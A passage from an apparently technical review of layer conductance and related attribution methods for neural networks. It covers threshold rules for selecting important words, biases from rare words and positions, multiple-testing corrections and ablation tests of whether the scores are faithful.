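| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Mean of the three | | | | | 0.063 | 0.18 |

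If the active words are those that score above the mean, signed averages select B and C, while absolute averages select only A.

The signed list contains the words with a positive net score over the four layers. A is missing because its positive and negative scores cancel, although it has the largest score in each of the first three layers. The absolute list shows which words had large scores, whether positive or negative. B and C each have the same signed and absolute average, but A's high absolute average raises the mean from 0.063 to 0.18, so B and C no longer pass the threshold.

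C also depends entirely on the fourth layer. Without that layer, the signed averages are 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C, so A and B become the active terms. Leaving out one layer at a time is an easy way to find words that, like C, depend on a single layer.

Rescaling the scores so that each layer sums to 1 gives another list. The scores total 0.5, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.16 in the four layers, and dividing by these totals changes the averages to 0.25 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.56 for C. Only C is now above the mean, largely because dividing by the fourth layer's small total enlarges its scores. An analyst who reports "the active terms" without stating how signs were treated, which layers were used and how scores were scaled could therefore mean any of four lists.

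### What an average over layers measures

When conductance covers the complete hidden states, the scores at each layer add up to the same change in output, but layers can divide that total differently among the words. A word's average score over layers therefore depends on through how many layers credit remains at its position.

In the two-word network described earlier, the position scores were 3 and 1 at the embeddings, and 0 and 4 one layer later. Averaging the two layers gives 1.5 for the first position and 2.5 for the second. The threshold is the mean of these averages, 2, so only the second word is active, even though the first accounts for three quarters of the output. A word whose information moves early to another position will have a low average, however much it matters to the output.

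Rahimi and colleagues avoid this problem in their brain study by keeping the layers separate. They slid a ten-word window, as in the positional-bias study, over stories that people had listened to in a brain scanner. In each layer, they averaged each word's conductance over the windows that contained it. A layer was dominant for a word if the word's average was highest in that layer, and they measured each layer's importance by the share of words for which it was dominant.

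Rahimi and colleagues found that every word averages about 0.1 in the last layer, whatever its part of speech, because the last word in each window gets the whole score there. A cut-off applied to that layer alone would select nearly every word or none.

The 0.1 threshold also affects which layer is dominant. If the ten scores in a window total 1, the average over all words is 0.1 in every layer. The last layer is then dominant for exactly those words that never score above average in an earlier layer. Rahimi and colleagues give much the same explanation for the last layer's apparent importance.

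The layers with high importance were also the ones whose conductance best predicted activity in the most places in the brain. The correlation was between 0.84 and 0.91 in the three models and held when the last layer was left out. But it fell to 0.57 in Llama 2 and 0.45 in Phi-2 without the first and last three layers, so layers near the two ends of the network accounted for much of the correlation.

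An average over all layers would also hide differences between models. In GPT-2, conductance distinguished word types mainly in early layers. In Llama 2, the differences between word types grew again in layers 18 to 26 and nearly reached their early level. Averaging these layers with the final ones would combine scores that depend on the word with scores that depend only on its position.

*Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance*, which averages absolute conductances within each block of an image encoder, scores no words at all. It averages the block scores over a task's images and divides the resulting list by its overall length to get $u_1, \dots, u_d$. Instead of a cut-off, it gives each block a weight:

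$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\eta u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta u_j}}$$

This formula converts the absolute averages of A, B and C to weights of 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17 when $\eta = 2$, and 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03 when $\eta = 5$. A tiny difference in score can't make a word drop out, but the analyst still has to choose $\eta$.

The study used these weights to compare tasks and predict which of 48 models would do best on a new task. Its rankings scored 14.7% higher than those of an earlier method. In a separate check on five models, though, conductance-based distances between tasks correlated only weakly (0.01 to 0.13) with differences in accuracy. The block averages seem useful for ranking models when combined over many tasks, but these results only weakly support drawing strong conclusions from any single average.

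### Rules for the cut-off

Hong and colleagues' scores for "The capital of France is" show how the main rules differ. Excluding the start-of-text marker, the scores were 8.94 for "capital", 5.06 for "France", 1.20 each for "The" and "is", and 1.02 for "of". These scores come from *DePass*, but the rules work the same way for conductance.

| Rule | Setting | Active terms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Above 1 | All five |
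| Fixed value | Above 2 | capital, France |
| Above the mean | Above 3.48 | capital, France |
| Top $k$ | $k = 1$ | capital |
| Top $k$ | $k = 3$ | capital, France, and either "The" or "is" |
| Share of total | 50% | capital |
| Share of total | 60% | capital, France |
| Share of total | 90% | capital, France, The, is |

A fixed threshold makes sense only if the scores share a scale, and scores for logits, scores for log probabilities and rescaled scores don't. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* rejects a constant threshold for a similar reason, since one feature might never reach a value that another exceeds almost all the time. Its threshold of 20% of each feature's maximum avoids this problem, but a maximum depends on a single observation and tends to rise as researchers add more text.

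A rule that selects words scoring above the mean always selects at least one word, unless all the scores are equal. If the scores are pure noise, it selects about half the words. A stricter threshold of two standard deviations above the mean can never select anything from a five-word prompt, because even a word with the entire score is no more than two standard deviations above the mean.

A top-$k$ rule fixes the length of the list in advance, which is convenient for comparing methods, but it can't show that nothing mattered or that twenty words mattered about equally. A quartile cutoff similarly fixes the share of tokens selected. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* reports that about 25% of tokens had high activation, but this follows from its choice of the top quarter. Its finding that these tokens made up nearly 76% of the change it measured is more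 informative.

**A share-of-total rule** ranks the words and keeps the smallest set whose scores add up to a chosen percentage of the total. The list gets longer as the credit spreads over more words. Rahimi and colleagues use a 60% rule in their brain study, but they apply it to gradient scores and select positions in the window rather than words. The first and last positions were selected most often. The rule needs nonnegative scores, because positive and negative scores can cancel and leave a total near zero.

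**A comparison with shuffled words** tests whether a word's average score is higher than expected by chance. If a word occurs 20 times, the analyst draws 20 scores at random from all the words, averages them, and repeats this 1,000 times. If 10 of the random averages are at least as high as the word's own, the p-value is $(10 + 1)/(1{,}000 + 1)$, or about 0.011. The draws should come from the same layers as the word's own scores and, if possible, the same positions.

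Shuffling the scores is different from shuffling the text. Running the model on a scrambled text shows how much the scores depend on word order, but it doesn't show which words stand out. Another option is to replace a word with random ones and recompute the scores. This holds position constant, although an out-of-place word may have a large effect of its own.

### Why rare words rise to the top

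A word's average score is less reliable when the word occurs only a few times. If a word's scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of its average over $n_w$ occurrences is $\sigma/\sqrt{n_w}$. Suppose all the scores are noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among 1,000 words that occur once each, the highest score will typically be about 3.2. Among 100 words that occur 100 times each, the highest average will typically be about 0.25. A ranking by average would therefore put rare words at the top, even though no word mattered.

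Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining care need assessment surveys*, ran into this problem when they averaged integrated gradients. From a collection of 72,680 German applications for care benefits, they used 50,876 to train a medical version of BERT to predict how much help each person needed, overall and in six areas of life. They then scored phrases of up to three words. For phrase $j$ and prediction task $t$, with $W^+_{ijt}$ as the positive score in application $i$, the average was

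$$I^{\text{avg}}_{tj} = \frac{\sum_i W^+_{ijt}}{\text{number of applications where } W^+_{ijt} \neq 0}$$

The top 20 phrases for each task occurred only once on average. For example, "cooking recipes" ranked first for the ability to look after oneself. Setting a minimum number of occurrences didn't help, because the new top phrases occurred exactly that many times. This is expected from the standard error, since the remaining phrases with the fewest occurrences have the least reliable averages.

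Another weakness of the formula is that it discards negative scores. A phrase that scores +1 in one application and −1 in nine others therefore gets an average of 1.

Şerbetci and colleagues also tried a weighted score:

$$I^{H}_{tj} = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right)\sum_i W^+_{ijt}$$

$H_j$ is the entropy of the phrase's scores across the seven tasks, which is high when the phrase contributes evenly to all of them. $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies of any phrase, so the weight in brackets is 1 for the phrase most specific to one task and 0 for the phrase whose scores are most evenly spread.

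The sum on the right was meant to improve on the average, but because it is a total, common phrases also rank higher. A phrase that scores 0.9 once has a total of 0.9, while one that scores 0.2 in 1,000 applications has a total of 200. With integrated gradients, the top phrases by this total occurred 3,383 times on average.

One of the researchers judged 140 phrases for each method. With the weighting, phrases that fitted the right task rose from 83% to 87% and phrases assigned to the wrong task fell from 13% to 1%, but irrelevant phrases rose from 4% to 13%. The weighting therefore made the list more representative of the applications and better at separating the tasks. It is less clear whether the list reflected what the model used, because this ranking did about as well as a random one in a removal test.

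A common alternative is to require that a word appear in at least a few texts. Talebi, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the performance and explainability of fine-tuned BERT models*, averaged integrated gradients for each word in requests for brain scans. For each of ten scanning protocols, they dropped words that appeared in fewer than three texts and kept the five with the highest averages. Even the least common protocol had 1,765 requests, so a word could qualify on very little evidence.

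Talebi and colleagues compared the lists with ratings from a radiologist, who scored each word 1 if it strongly influenced their decision, 0.5 if it slightly did and 0 if it did not. The ratings show whether the model's words look sensible to an expert, but a model can reach a decision for different reasons from a radiologist. BERT and RoBERTa produced the same top five words, which is reassuring, although both were trained on the same requests.

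A word's average score also depends on whether low scores are dropped before averaging. In *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy From Radiology Reports* (2026), Fan, Liang and colleagues scored words with absolute integrated gradients at the embedding layer. They kept the 15 highest-scoring words in each report, added up each word's scores over all the reports, and divided by its number of occurrences. If the count includes only the occurrences that made the top 15, a word that scores 0.9 in one report and 0.01 in 99 others can average 0.9 instead of 0.019.

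Fan and colleagues interpret the highest-scoring words, such as "huge" and "irregularly", as evidence for a malignant tumour. That is medically plausible, but absolute scores can't show it, because a word that strongly favoured a benign result would score just as high.

Counting how often something scores highly, instead of averaging its scores, can keep one extreme score from dominating. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) used a form of integrated gradients to find the highest-scoring 5% of neurons in each layer of Llama 3 for each partial sentence. For each of four parts of speech, they then kept the 100 neurons that appeared most often in these groups.

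This works well for neurons because every neuron is present for every sentence. Words occur in only some prompts, so a fair count has to be the share of a word's occurrences that score highly. A word that occurs once and scores highly then has a share of 100%, and the rare-word problem returns.

A better remedy is to pull uncertain averages toward the overall average $\mu$:

$$\tilde{S}(w) = \frac{n_w S(w) + k\mu}{n_w + k}$$

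With $\mu = 0$ and $k = 10$, a word that scored 0.9 once gets 0.08, while a word that averaged 0.3 over 100 occurrences gets 0.27. The shuffle test also handles rare words well, because random averages of one or two scores vary widely, so a rare word needs a high average to pass.

Reporting top-word lists for several minimum counts lets readers see how much the list depends on the minimum. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Zhou, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports top-ten lists for minimums of 1, 10 and 100. Its 200 medical texts contained 6,369 different tokens, of which 1,073 occurred at least ten times and 87 at least 100 times. With integrated gradients, words about study design, such as "cohort" and "blind", appeared in the lists for the two higher minimums. With a minimum of 1, the list also included years and medical topics.

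### Position, length and repeated text

A word can score highly because of where it appears. The positional-bias study showed that conductance is concentrated at the end of the text in deeper layers. Suppose a 12-layer model processes a 20-word prompt, and the scores in each layer total 1. The last word gets the whole score in the last layer, which adds 1/12, or 0.083, to its average. This is above the mean of 0.05 across the 20 words, so the last word is active even if it scores zero in the other eleven layers.

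Leaving out the last layer removes this guarantee but not the general trend. A better check is to subtract the average score for each position and layer, or to use sliding windows so that every word appears at every position. Neither works for fixed wording, such as "Answer:" at the end of every prompt. The analyst has to move or rephrase it to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of its position.

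Prompt length affects most of the rules. If scores total 1 in each prompt, the average is 0.1 in a ten-word prompt and 0.02 in a fifty-word prompt. A cut-off of 0.05 is therefore half the average in the shorter prompt and 2.5 times the average in the longer one. Multiplying every score by the number of words in its prompt fixes this by making the average 1 in both.

Adding filler to a prompt can also change which words the above-the-mean rule marks as active. If three words score 5, 2 and 2, the mean is 3 and only the first word is active. Adding three words that score 0 lowers the mean to 1.5, so all three original words become active.

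Adding scores instead of averaging them can measure length directly. Rahimi and colleagues added up the scores of the words spoken during each 1.5-second brain scan. In the last layer, every word contributes about 1 when it is in the final position and almost nothing elsewhere, so the sum is about the number of words. They point this out and treat the last layer's scores as a measure of speaking rate.

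Long texts can also have too much influence on an average. Suppose a word scores 0.1 in each of nine occurrences in one text and 0.9 in its only occurrence in another. The average over all occurrences is 0.18, but averaging within each text first and then across texts gives 0.5. The first average describes a typical occurrence and the second a typical text, so researchers should state which average they report.

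Repeated occurrences may also provide less evidence than they seem to. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) has a helpful table format for reporting this, with each token's mean, standard error and number of occurrences, although the paper counts events inside a model and doesn't calculate attributions. The token "2" has a mean of 16.56 and a standard error of 0.06 over 1,066 occurrences, and "7" has a mean of 16.17 and a standard error of 0.32 over 35. The difference could easily be due to chance, but a ranked list without standard errors wouldn't show that.

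In the same table, "Today" occurs 100 times in 100 documents with a standard error of 0.00, probably because every document starts with the same text. A model that processes text from left to right would produce the same result each time, so the 100 occurrences amount to one observation.

Words from the same text are not independent. Zhou and colleagues treat each of their 80,901 tokens as a unit of analysis, but the tokens come from only 200 texts. Resampling whole texts and recalculating the averages each time gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty.

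### Testing many words and choosing the threshold

Even a good test will pass some words by chance if an analyst tests enough of them. At a p-value threshold of 0.05, about 54 of the 1,073 tokens that occur at least ten times in Zhou and colleagues' texts would pass if none of them mattered. Testing each token separately in 12 layers would raise the number of chance passes to about 640.

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted p-value by the number of tests. *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses it to decide which of 259,744 values in a model's layers respond to a task. At an overall level of 0.0001, each value needs a p-value of at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. For 1,073 words and an overall level of 0.05, the limit is about 0.00005. A shuffle test needs more than 21,000 shuffles to reach that limit, so the usual 1,000 are not enough.

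The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The first $k$ words are then active. With $q = 0.05$, no more than about 5% of the words on such lists should be there by chance, averaged over many studies. This limit usually suits a list of active terms better than Bonferroni, which aims to avoid even one false entry.

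No correction helps if the analyst tries several thresholds and reports the one that gives the most sensible list. Saki Norouzi and colleagues looked at results before choosing their cut-offs, which were the top 5% and the 100 most frequent neurons. But they used separate sentences to test whether the chosen neurons could predict the next word's part of speech, and they compared disabling those neurons with disabling random ones. An analyst can similarly check a threshold for words by choosing it on half of the prompts and applying it unchanged to the rest.

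The list can also depend on a particular training run. *Characterizing highly conserved fragments in 3′UTRs via statistical and transfer learning approaches*, a study of genetic sequences, averages each token's integrated gradients within each of ten separately trained models. It then selects the ten tokens with the highest median across the models, so one unusual model has little influence. An analyst with a single published language model can't compare training runs, but can vary the prompts or the baseline instead.

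The simplest check is to move the threshold and see what happens to the list. For A, B and C, the results are:

| Cut-off | Active by signed average | Active by absolute average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | B, C | A, B, C |
| 0.095 | B | A, B |
| 0.15 | None | A |
| 0.4 | None | None |

The signed list goes from two words to none as the cut-off rises from 0.09 to 0.1, so which words it includes depends almost entirely on the cut-off. By absolute average, A remains the only active term from 0.1 up to 0.35. For the France prompt, any cut-off from 1.20 up to 5.06 gives "capital" and "France". A wide range like this is good evidence that the list doesn't depend on the exact cut-off, though it isn't evidence that the scores are right.

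## Whether the scores predict what happens when something is removed

Researchers usually check whether the scores are right by removing the highest-scoring words or units, running the model again and seeing how much the output changes. They call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model computes, and most tests of faithfulness work this way.

### How a removal test works

To ablate a hidden unit, a researcher overwrites its value and lets the rest of the network run as usual. The new value can be zero, the unit's average over many texts, or its value for another text, such as "The capital of Italy is". To ablate a word, the researcher deletes it, blocks attention to it, sets its embedding to zero, or replaces it with another word.

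Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures to compare word scores with the results. The top-$k$ drop removes the $k$ highest-scoring words from the input $X$ and records how far the log probability of the model's original answer $Y$ falls:

$$\text{drop}_k = \log P(Y \mid X) - \log P(Y \mid X \text{ without its top } k \text{ words})$$

The other measure removes many random groups of words and adds up the scores of the words that remain after each removal. It then calculates the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer. This is a stricter test. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 5, 4 and 3, and another gives them 5, 1 and 1. The top-1 drop is the same for both methods, but the correlation can differ, because the first method predicts that removing the top word does less damage than removing the other two together, while the second predicts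 that it does more.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested a method that learns from ablations which attention heads to rely on. It did better on both measures than scoring by the size of the plain gradient in Llama 3.1, Phi-3.5 and a DeepSeek reasoning model. They didn't test integrated gradients or conductance.

Removing a word can produce an input unlike anything in the model's training data. Deleting "France" leaves "The capital of is", and the probability of "Paris" then falls partly because the information is gone and partly because the sentence is broken. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) discuss the objection that a prediction for a damaged text may reveal little about how the model processed the intact one.

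Hidden units raise the same difficulty. If a unit's value is always close to 5, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they have never received. The unit's average is a safer replacement, but the averages of several units may never occur together. For example, if one unit is always 1 when another is 0, and 0 when the other is 1, setting both to 0.5 creates a state that no text produces. Replacement values taken from a second real text are each realistic, but the network then contains a mixture of values from two texts.

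A common control is to remove the same number of words or units at random. If this does as much harm as removing the high-scoring ones, the scores are no better than random choice at picking out what matters. The control is fair only if the random items resemble the high-scoring ones in other ways, such as their position in the text.

### The 2018 tests of conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues ran the first ablation tests of conductance on convolutional networks, which predate transformers. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, switched off each one in turn and recorded how far the raw score of the predicted label fell. They repeated the process for the other three scores and ran a similar test on 100 inputs to their sentiment network. The correlations between the scores and the effects of ablation were:

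| Score | Image network | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Conductance did well, but gradient times activation did better on both networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the test artificially favours gradient times activation, because switching off one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient in one large step. If a filter has value $y$, removing it changes the output by $F(y) - F(0)$. When the output is linear in $y$, this change equals $y \cdot \partial F/\partial y$, which is gradient times activation.

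The argument is strongest when units can replace one another. Let $y_1 = y_2 = x$ and $F = \min(y_1 + y_2, 1)$, with $x$ going from 0 to 1:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when removed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conductance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, because the other is enough to keep it at 1. Gradient times activation correctly predicts this but misses the effect of removing both units, which conductance gets right.

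Even so, gradient times activation isn't always the better predictor of what a single removal does. In the earlier saturation example, where $y$ reaches 2 and the output is $\min(y, 1)$, removing the unit lowers the output by 1, which matches its conductance but not its gradient times activation. The correlations of 0.92 and 0.99 therefore show that, for most of these filters, the gradient at the real input was a good guide to the effect of removing that filter alone. The simpler score is the better choice for estimating that effect, at least in networks like these. Single removals can't show which method better divides the credit among units that can compensate for each other's removal.

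The test also compares conductance with a slightly different quantity, the effect of setting a filter's output to zero. Conductance measures the change from the filter's value at the baseline, which may not be zero, so the two would disagree for some filters even if both were exact. The correlation for the image network also covers only ten high-scoring filters per image, out of 5,484, so it can't show whether conductance gave low scores to other important filters.

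Removing several filters together is a better test. Dhamdhere and colleagues counted how many high-conductance filters they had to switch off before the image network changed its prediction. The average was 3.7. Only three of the 100 images needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. Switching off the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five images. This is good evidence that filters with high conductance matter to the prediction. It would be more persuasive with results for random filters and for gradient times activation, the score that did better in the other test.

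Conductance also did better overall in the feature-selection test described earlier, which involves no ablation, but its lead varied between sets of labels. With five filters and five randomly chosen labels, it reached 88% accuracy, compared with 68% for gradient times activation. For five kinds of boat, it reached 49% (40 of 82 correct), compared with 45% (37 of 82) for internal influence. With fifteen filters, internal influence was ahead by one image.

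Dhamdhere and colleagues concluded that the network understands negation and has dedicated filters for it. Besides the "not good" filters described earlier, they looked for filters with high conductance for "not bad" and found that these also had high conductance for sentences containing phrases such as "never boring" and "never fails". These sentences are consistent with their conclusion, but they used conductance both to select the filters and as evidence of what the filters do. A more direct test would switch the filters off and see whether the network began to rate "this is not good" as positive.

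### The comparison with DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues designed a test that suits conductance better. They used the digit classifier mentioned earlier, also a convolutional network, and ablated units by setting them to the values they take for a black image, which was the baseline for the scores. They ablated at once the 10% of units in a layer that differed most from their baseline values, then compared the change in output with the sum of those units' scores. Completeness would have guaranteed a match if they had ablated the whole layer, so the test measures how well the scores add up for part of a layer.

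They also tested DeepLIFT, an older method that uses fixed rules instead of integration to divide up the change from a baseline. Its Rescale rule replaces the gradient of each nonlinear function with the function's total change in output divided by its total change in input. In the saturated function from earlier, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with $x$ going from 0 to 2, the input to the ReLU falls by 2 and its output falls by 1. The ratio is 0.5, so $x$ gets $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, which is the right answer and requires no intermediate steps.

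A second rule, RevealCancel, handles positive and negative contributions separately. Suppose a network computes $\min(x_1, x_2)$ as $x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. RevealCancel gives each input a score of one half, as the Shapley–Shubik method does, while the Rescale rule gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, as integrated gradients does. By default, DeepLIFT uses RevealCancel in fully connected layers and Rescale in convolutional ones.

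| Method | Average error, first layer | Average error, second layer | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Gradient times change in unit | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, default | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |

The first three methods gave almost the same results, so following the path was no better here than using a single gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that this may not hold elsewhere, because a single gradient fails under saturation. DeepLIFT's default cut the error by 43% in the second layer and ran far faster, although better batching would have narrowed the difference in speed. However, DeepLIFT's rules depend on how the network carries out a calculation, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores.

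### Conductance in a search model

In *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest test of conductance in a transformer. They studied MonoBERT, a version of BERT that reads a search query and a passage together and labels the passage relevant or non-relevant. They computed conductance using Shrikumar and colleagues' formula with 100 steps. For each unit, they summed the conductances over all tokens and averaged the result over many examples. The scores therefore rank units for a task but don't show which words mattered.

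The baseline was chosen by experiment. On 1,000 inputs, the probability of the correct label, "relevant", exceeded that of "non-relevant" by almost 1 on average. Replacing every token with padding reduced this difference to 0.21, but replacing the embeddings with zeros reduced it only to 0.67. Zero embeddings, the default in Captum, were therefore far from neutral for this model.

Vast and colleagues then set the highest-scoring units to zero and had the model rank each relevant passage against 20 others. The table gives the percentage loss in ranking quality on MS MARCO, the collection used to train the model. The quality measure, nDCG@10, is higher when relevant passages rank nearer the top.

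| Units set to zero | 0.01% of units | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest conductance for "non-relevant" | 2.4 | 42.9 | 52.1 |
| Highest conductance for "relevant" | 3.1 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| Highest average for the two labels | −0.6 | 29.3 | 37.4 |
| Random units in the same layers | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Removing 0.1% of the model's units, about 200 with high conductance for "non-relevant", reduced its ranking quality by over 40%. Removing random units had almost no effect on average over 50 attempts. On five other collections, removing the same high-conductance units reduced ranking quality by 35.6% on average, and the loss was statistically significant in all five. This is strong evidence that conductance can be used to find important units in a transformer.

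However, removing the 1% of units with the highest conductance for "relevant" reduced performance by only 9%, and the loss wasn't statistically significant, so high conductance doesn't guarantee a large effect on the task. Vast and colleagues also didn't compare conductance with any simpler score, so their experiment shows that it does better than chance but doesn't show whether the integration is worthwhile. When they repeated the work with zero embeddings as the baseline, the largest losses were smaller, but their conclusions stayed the same.

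### Relevance propagation

Tests on newer language models mostly use methods related to conductance. Song, Yin and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, tried to save computation by switching off the neurons with the lowest scores. On Phi-2, scoring neurons by integrated gradients or by gradient times output preserved answer quality about equally well, and both worked better than scoring them by the size of their outputs. Their version of integrated gradients scales each neuron's own value up from zero, so it isn't conductance.

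Song and colleagues also found that switching off some neurons changes the scores of others, both in the same layer and in later ones. A ranking that was right for the intact model can therefore be wrong once half the neurons are off. They added a correction for the effect between layers, which let them switch off up to 70% of neurons during question answering and summarisation while losing less than 5% of accuracy.

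Relevance propagation is the main gradient-based alternative to layer conductance. It starts with the output and works backwards, dividing that value among the inputs to each operation. AttnLRP and RelP do this by changing the backward pass for particular parts of a transformer. These changes are necessary because multiplying inputs by ordinary gradients can give scores that don't add up to the output. If a network computes $x \cdot x$ and $x$ is 3, the output is 9, but the input times the gradient is $3 \times 6 = 18$. RelP's halving rule halves the gradient, which brings the total back to 9.

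In their study of grammar, Arora and colleagues scored the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four tasks. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, set the others to their average values and tested the reduced model on 40 new pairs. If $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one, measured as a difference in logits, the share that survives is

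$$\text{share} = \frac{m(\text{kept neurons}) - m(\text{none kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{none kept})}$$

For example, if $m$ is 4 for the full model, 0.5 with no neurons kept and 3.3 with the chosen ones, the share is 80%. With about 200 neurons chosen by RelP, the share was close to 100%, and ablating just those neurons removed nearly all of the preference. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well.

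That result is evidence against IG-activations, the version that moves hidden values along a straight line. It is weaker evidence about conductance, which follows a different path and which Arora and colleagues didn't test. They also used only ten steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommended.

RelP had less of an advantage on a second benchmark, which covers whole attention heads and MLP blocks. This benchmark measures how far the reduced model's behaviour is from the full model's, so lower is better. RelP and a method that uses one ordinary gradient both averaged 0.08 over five tasks. IG-inputs, the method in the comparison most similar to conductance, averaged 0.10, IG-activations 0.16 and a random choice 0.74. Integration didn't help on average, though IG-inputs scored close to the two best methods.

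Arora and colleagues then tested what some of the neurons do, a kind of follow-up missing from the work on the negation filters. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Scaling down the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

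### Learned masks

Instead of deriving scores from gradients by a fixed formula, a researcher can train them to pass a removal test. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give each component a score $s_i$ and turn the scores into a mask:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i + c)}}, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

The number $k$ sets how many components to keep, and the constant $c$ makes the mask values add up to $k$. Each component's new value is its mask value $\alpha_i$ times its original value, plus $1 - \alpha_i$ times its value from a contrasting text. If three components score 2, 0 and −2, their mask values are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when $k = 1$, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when $k = 2$.

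Each training step uses a new random budget and adjusts the scores so that the masked model keeps its original answer, so one set of scores has to work for both small and large budgets. Older mask methods add a penalty for keeping components and need a separate mask for each size. Repeating them over a range of sizes took about 50 times as much computation.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests such methods on four language models and several tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. On its official leaderboard, *Matryoshka Attribution* scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95. On the public test set, *Matryoshka Attribution* did significantly better than every method Arora and colleagues compared it with, including integrated gradients, AttnLRP and ablating components one at a time.

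The benchmark measures how much of the full model's preference for the right answer survives in reduced models of many sizes, then averages the results. If the reduced models behaved like the full model at every size, the score would be 1. The leading score of 5.6 means that the reduced models preferred the right answer much more strongly than the full model does, because they contain components that promote the answer and leave out others that work against it. This is useful for finding what drives an answer, but the reduced models don't closely match the full model's normal behaviour.

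Arora and colleagues point out this problem themselves. They also note that the average gives most of its weight to large budgets, so even a random ordering scores about 0.25 because the largest "reduced" model includes everything. Their proposed alternative, compactness, measures how often the reduced model still prefers the right answer, and it gives the step from 0.1% to 1% of components as much weight as the step from 10% to 100%. By this measure, integrated gradients were close to the learned masks and sometimes ahead, until Arora and colleagues changed the masks' training to favour small budgets.

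This comparison tested a method closer to conductance than the neuron study did, the IG-inputs version of integrated gradients, but it also left out conductance itself. The weaker gradient methods disagreed with the learned masks mainly about MLP blocks, not attention heads, which is a reason to be careful with MLP scores like those in Rahimi and colleagues' brain study.

The learned scores also have limits. They are trained on the same kind of intervention that the benchmark uses, so we should expect them to do well on it. They rank components by importance to a whole task and don't divide a single prediction among them, so they don't replace a method that has to explain a single prompt. They still look like the better choice for someone who wants to find the components behind a task and has pairs of contrasting prompts.

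### Replacing the highest-scoring words

Word scores have had fewer tests, and those described here used integrated gradients and other input methods, not conductance. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) had five models predict the next word in a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The models had one to two billion parameters, and three were transformers. The researchers scored the preceding words, in contexts of at least 640 words, using integrated gradients with 20 steps and a zero baseline. They then replaced the highest-scoring words with other words from the chapter, chosen either at random or to match the part of speech. As a control, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen words.

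Replacing the top-scoring words raised the prediction loss substantially in every model, while replacing random words raised it only a little. Because the replacements were real words, this test avoids the gaps and blank vectors that deletion creates, but many of the new sentences must have made little sense.

The weakness in this comparison is that the random words weren't matched for position. Proietti and colleagues found that the top words for this task clustered at the very end of the context and, in most models, at the very beginning, while randomly chosen words are usually hundreds of words away from the prediction. Changing the last few words before a gap would damage the prediction no matter how they were chosen, so the result may partly reflect how recent the top words were. A control that replaced random words at similar positions would show whether it does. The result also depends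 on the task. When the models' hidden states were used to predict readers' brain activity, replacing random words also did substantial damage.

### When a method scores well by keeping more words

Some tests use the scores as probabilities instead of removing a fixed number of words. If word $i$ has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, the test keeps its embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the full text and for the reduced one, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. The sufficiency score is

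$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta)}{\Delta_0}$$

If $\Delta_0$ is 0.8 and $\Delta$ is 0.6, the score is 0.25. A companion measure, Soft-NC, instead removes each word with probability $s_i$ and is calculated as $\Delta/\Delta_0$, so a large change counts as success.

Huang and Chan found a flaw in this design. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, and the model's output naturally stays closer to the original. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

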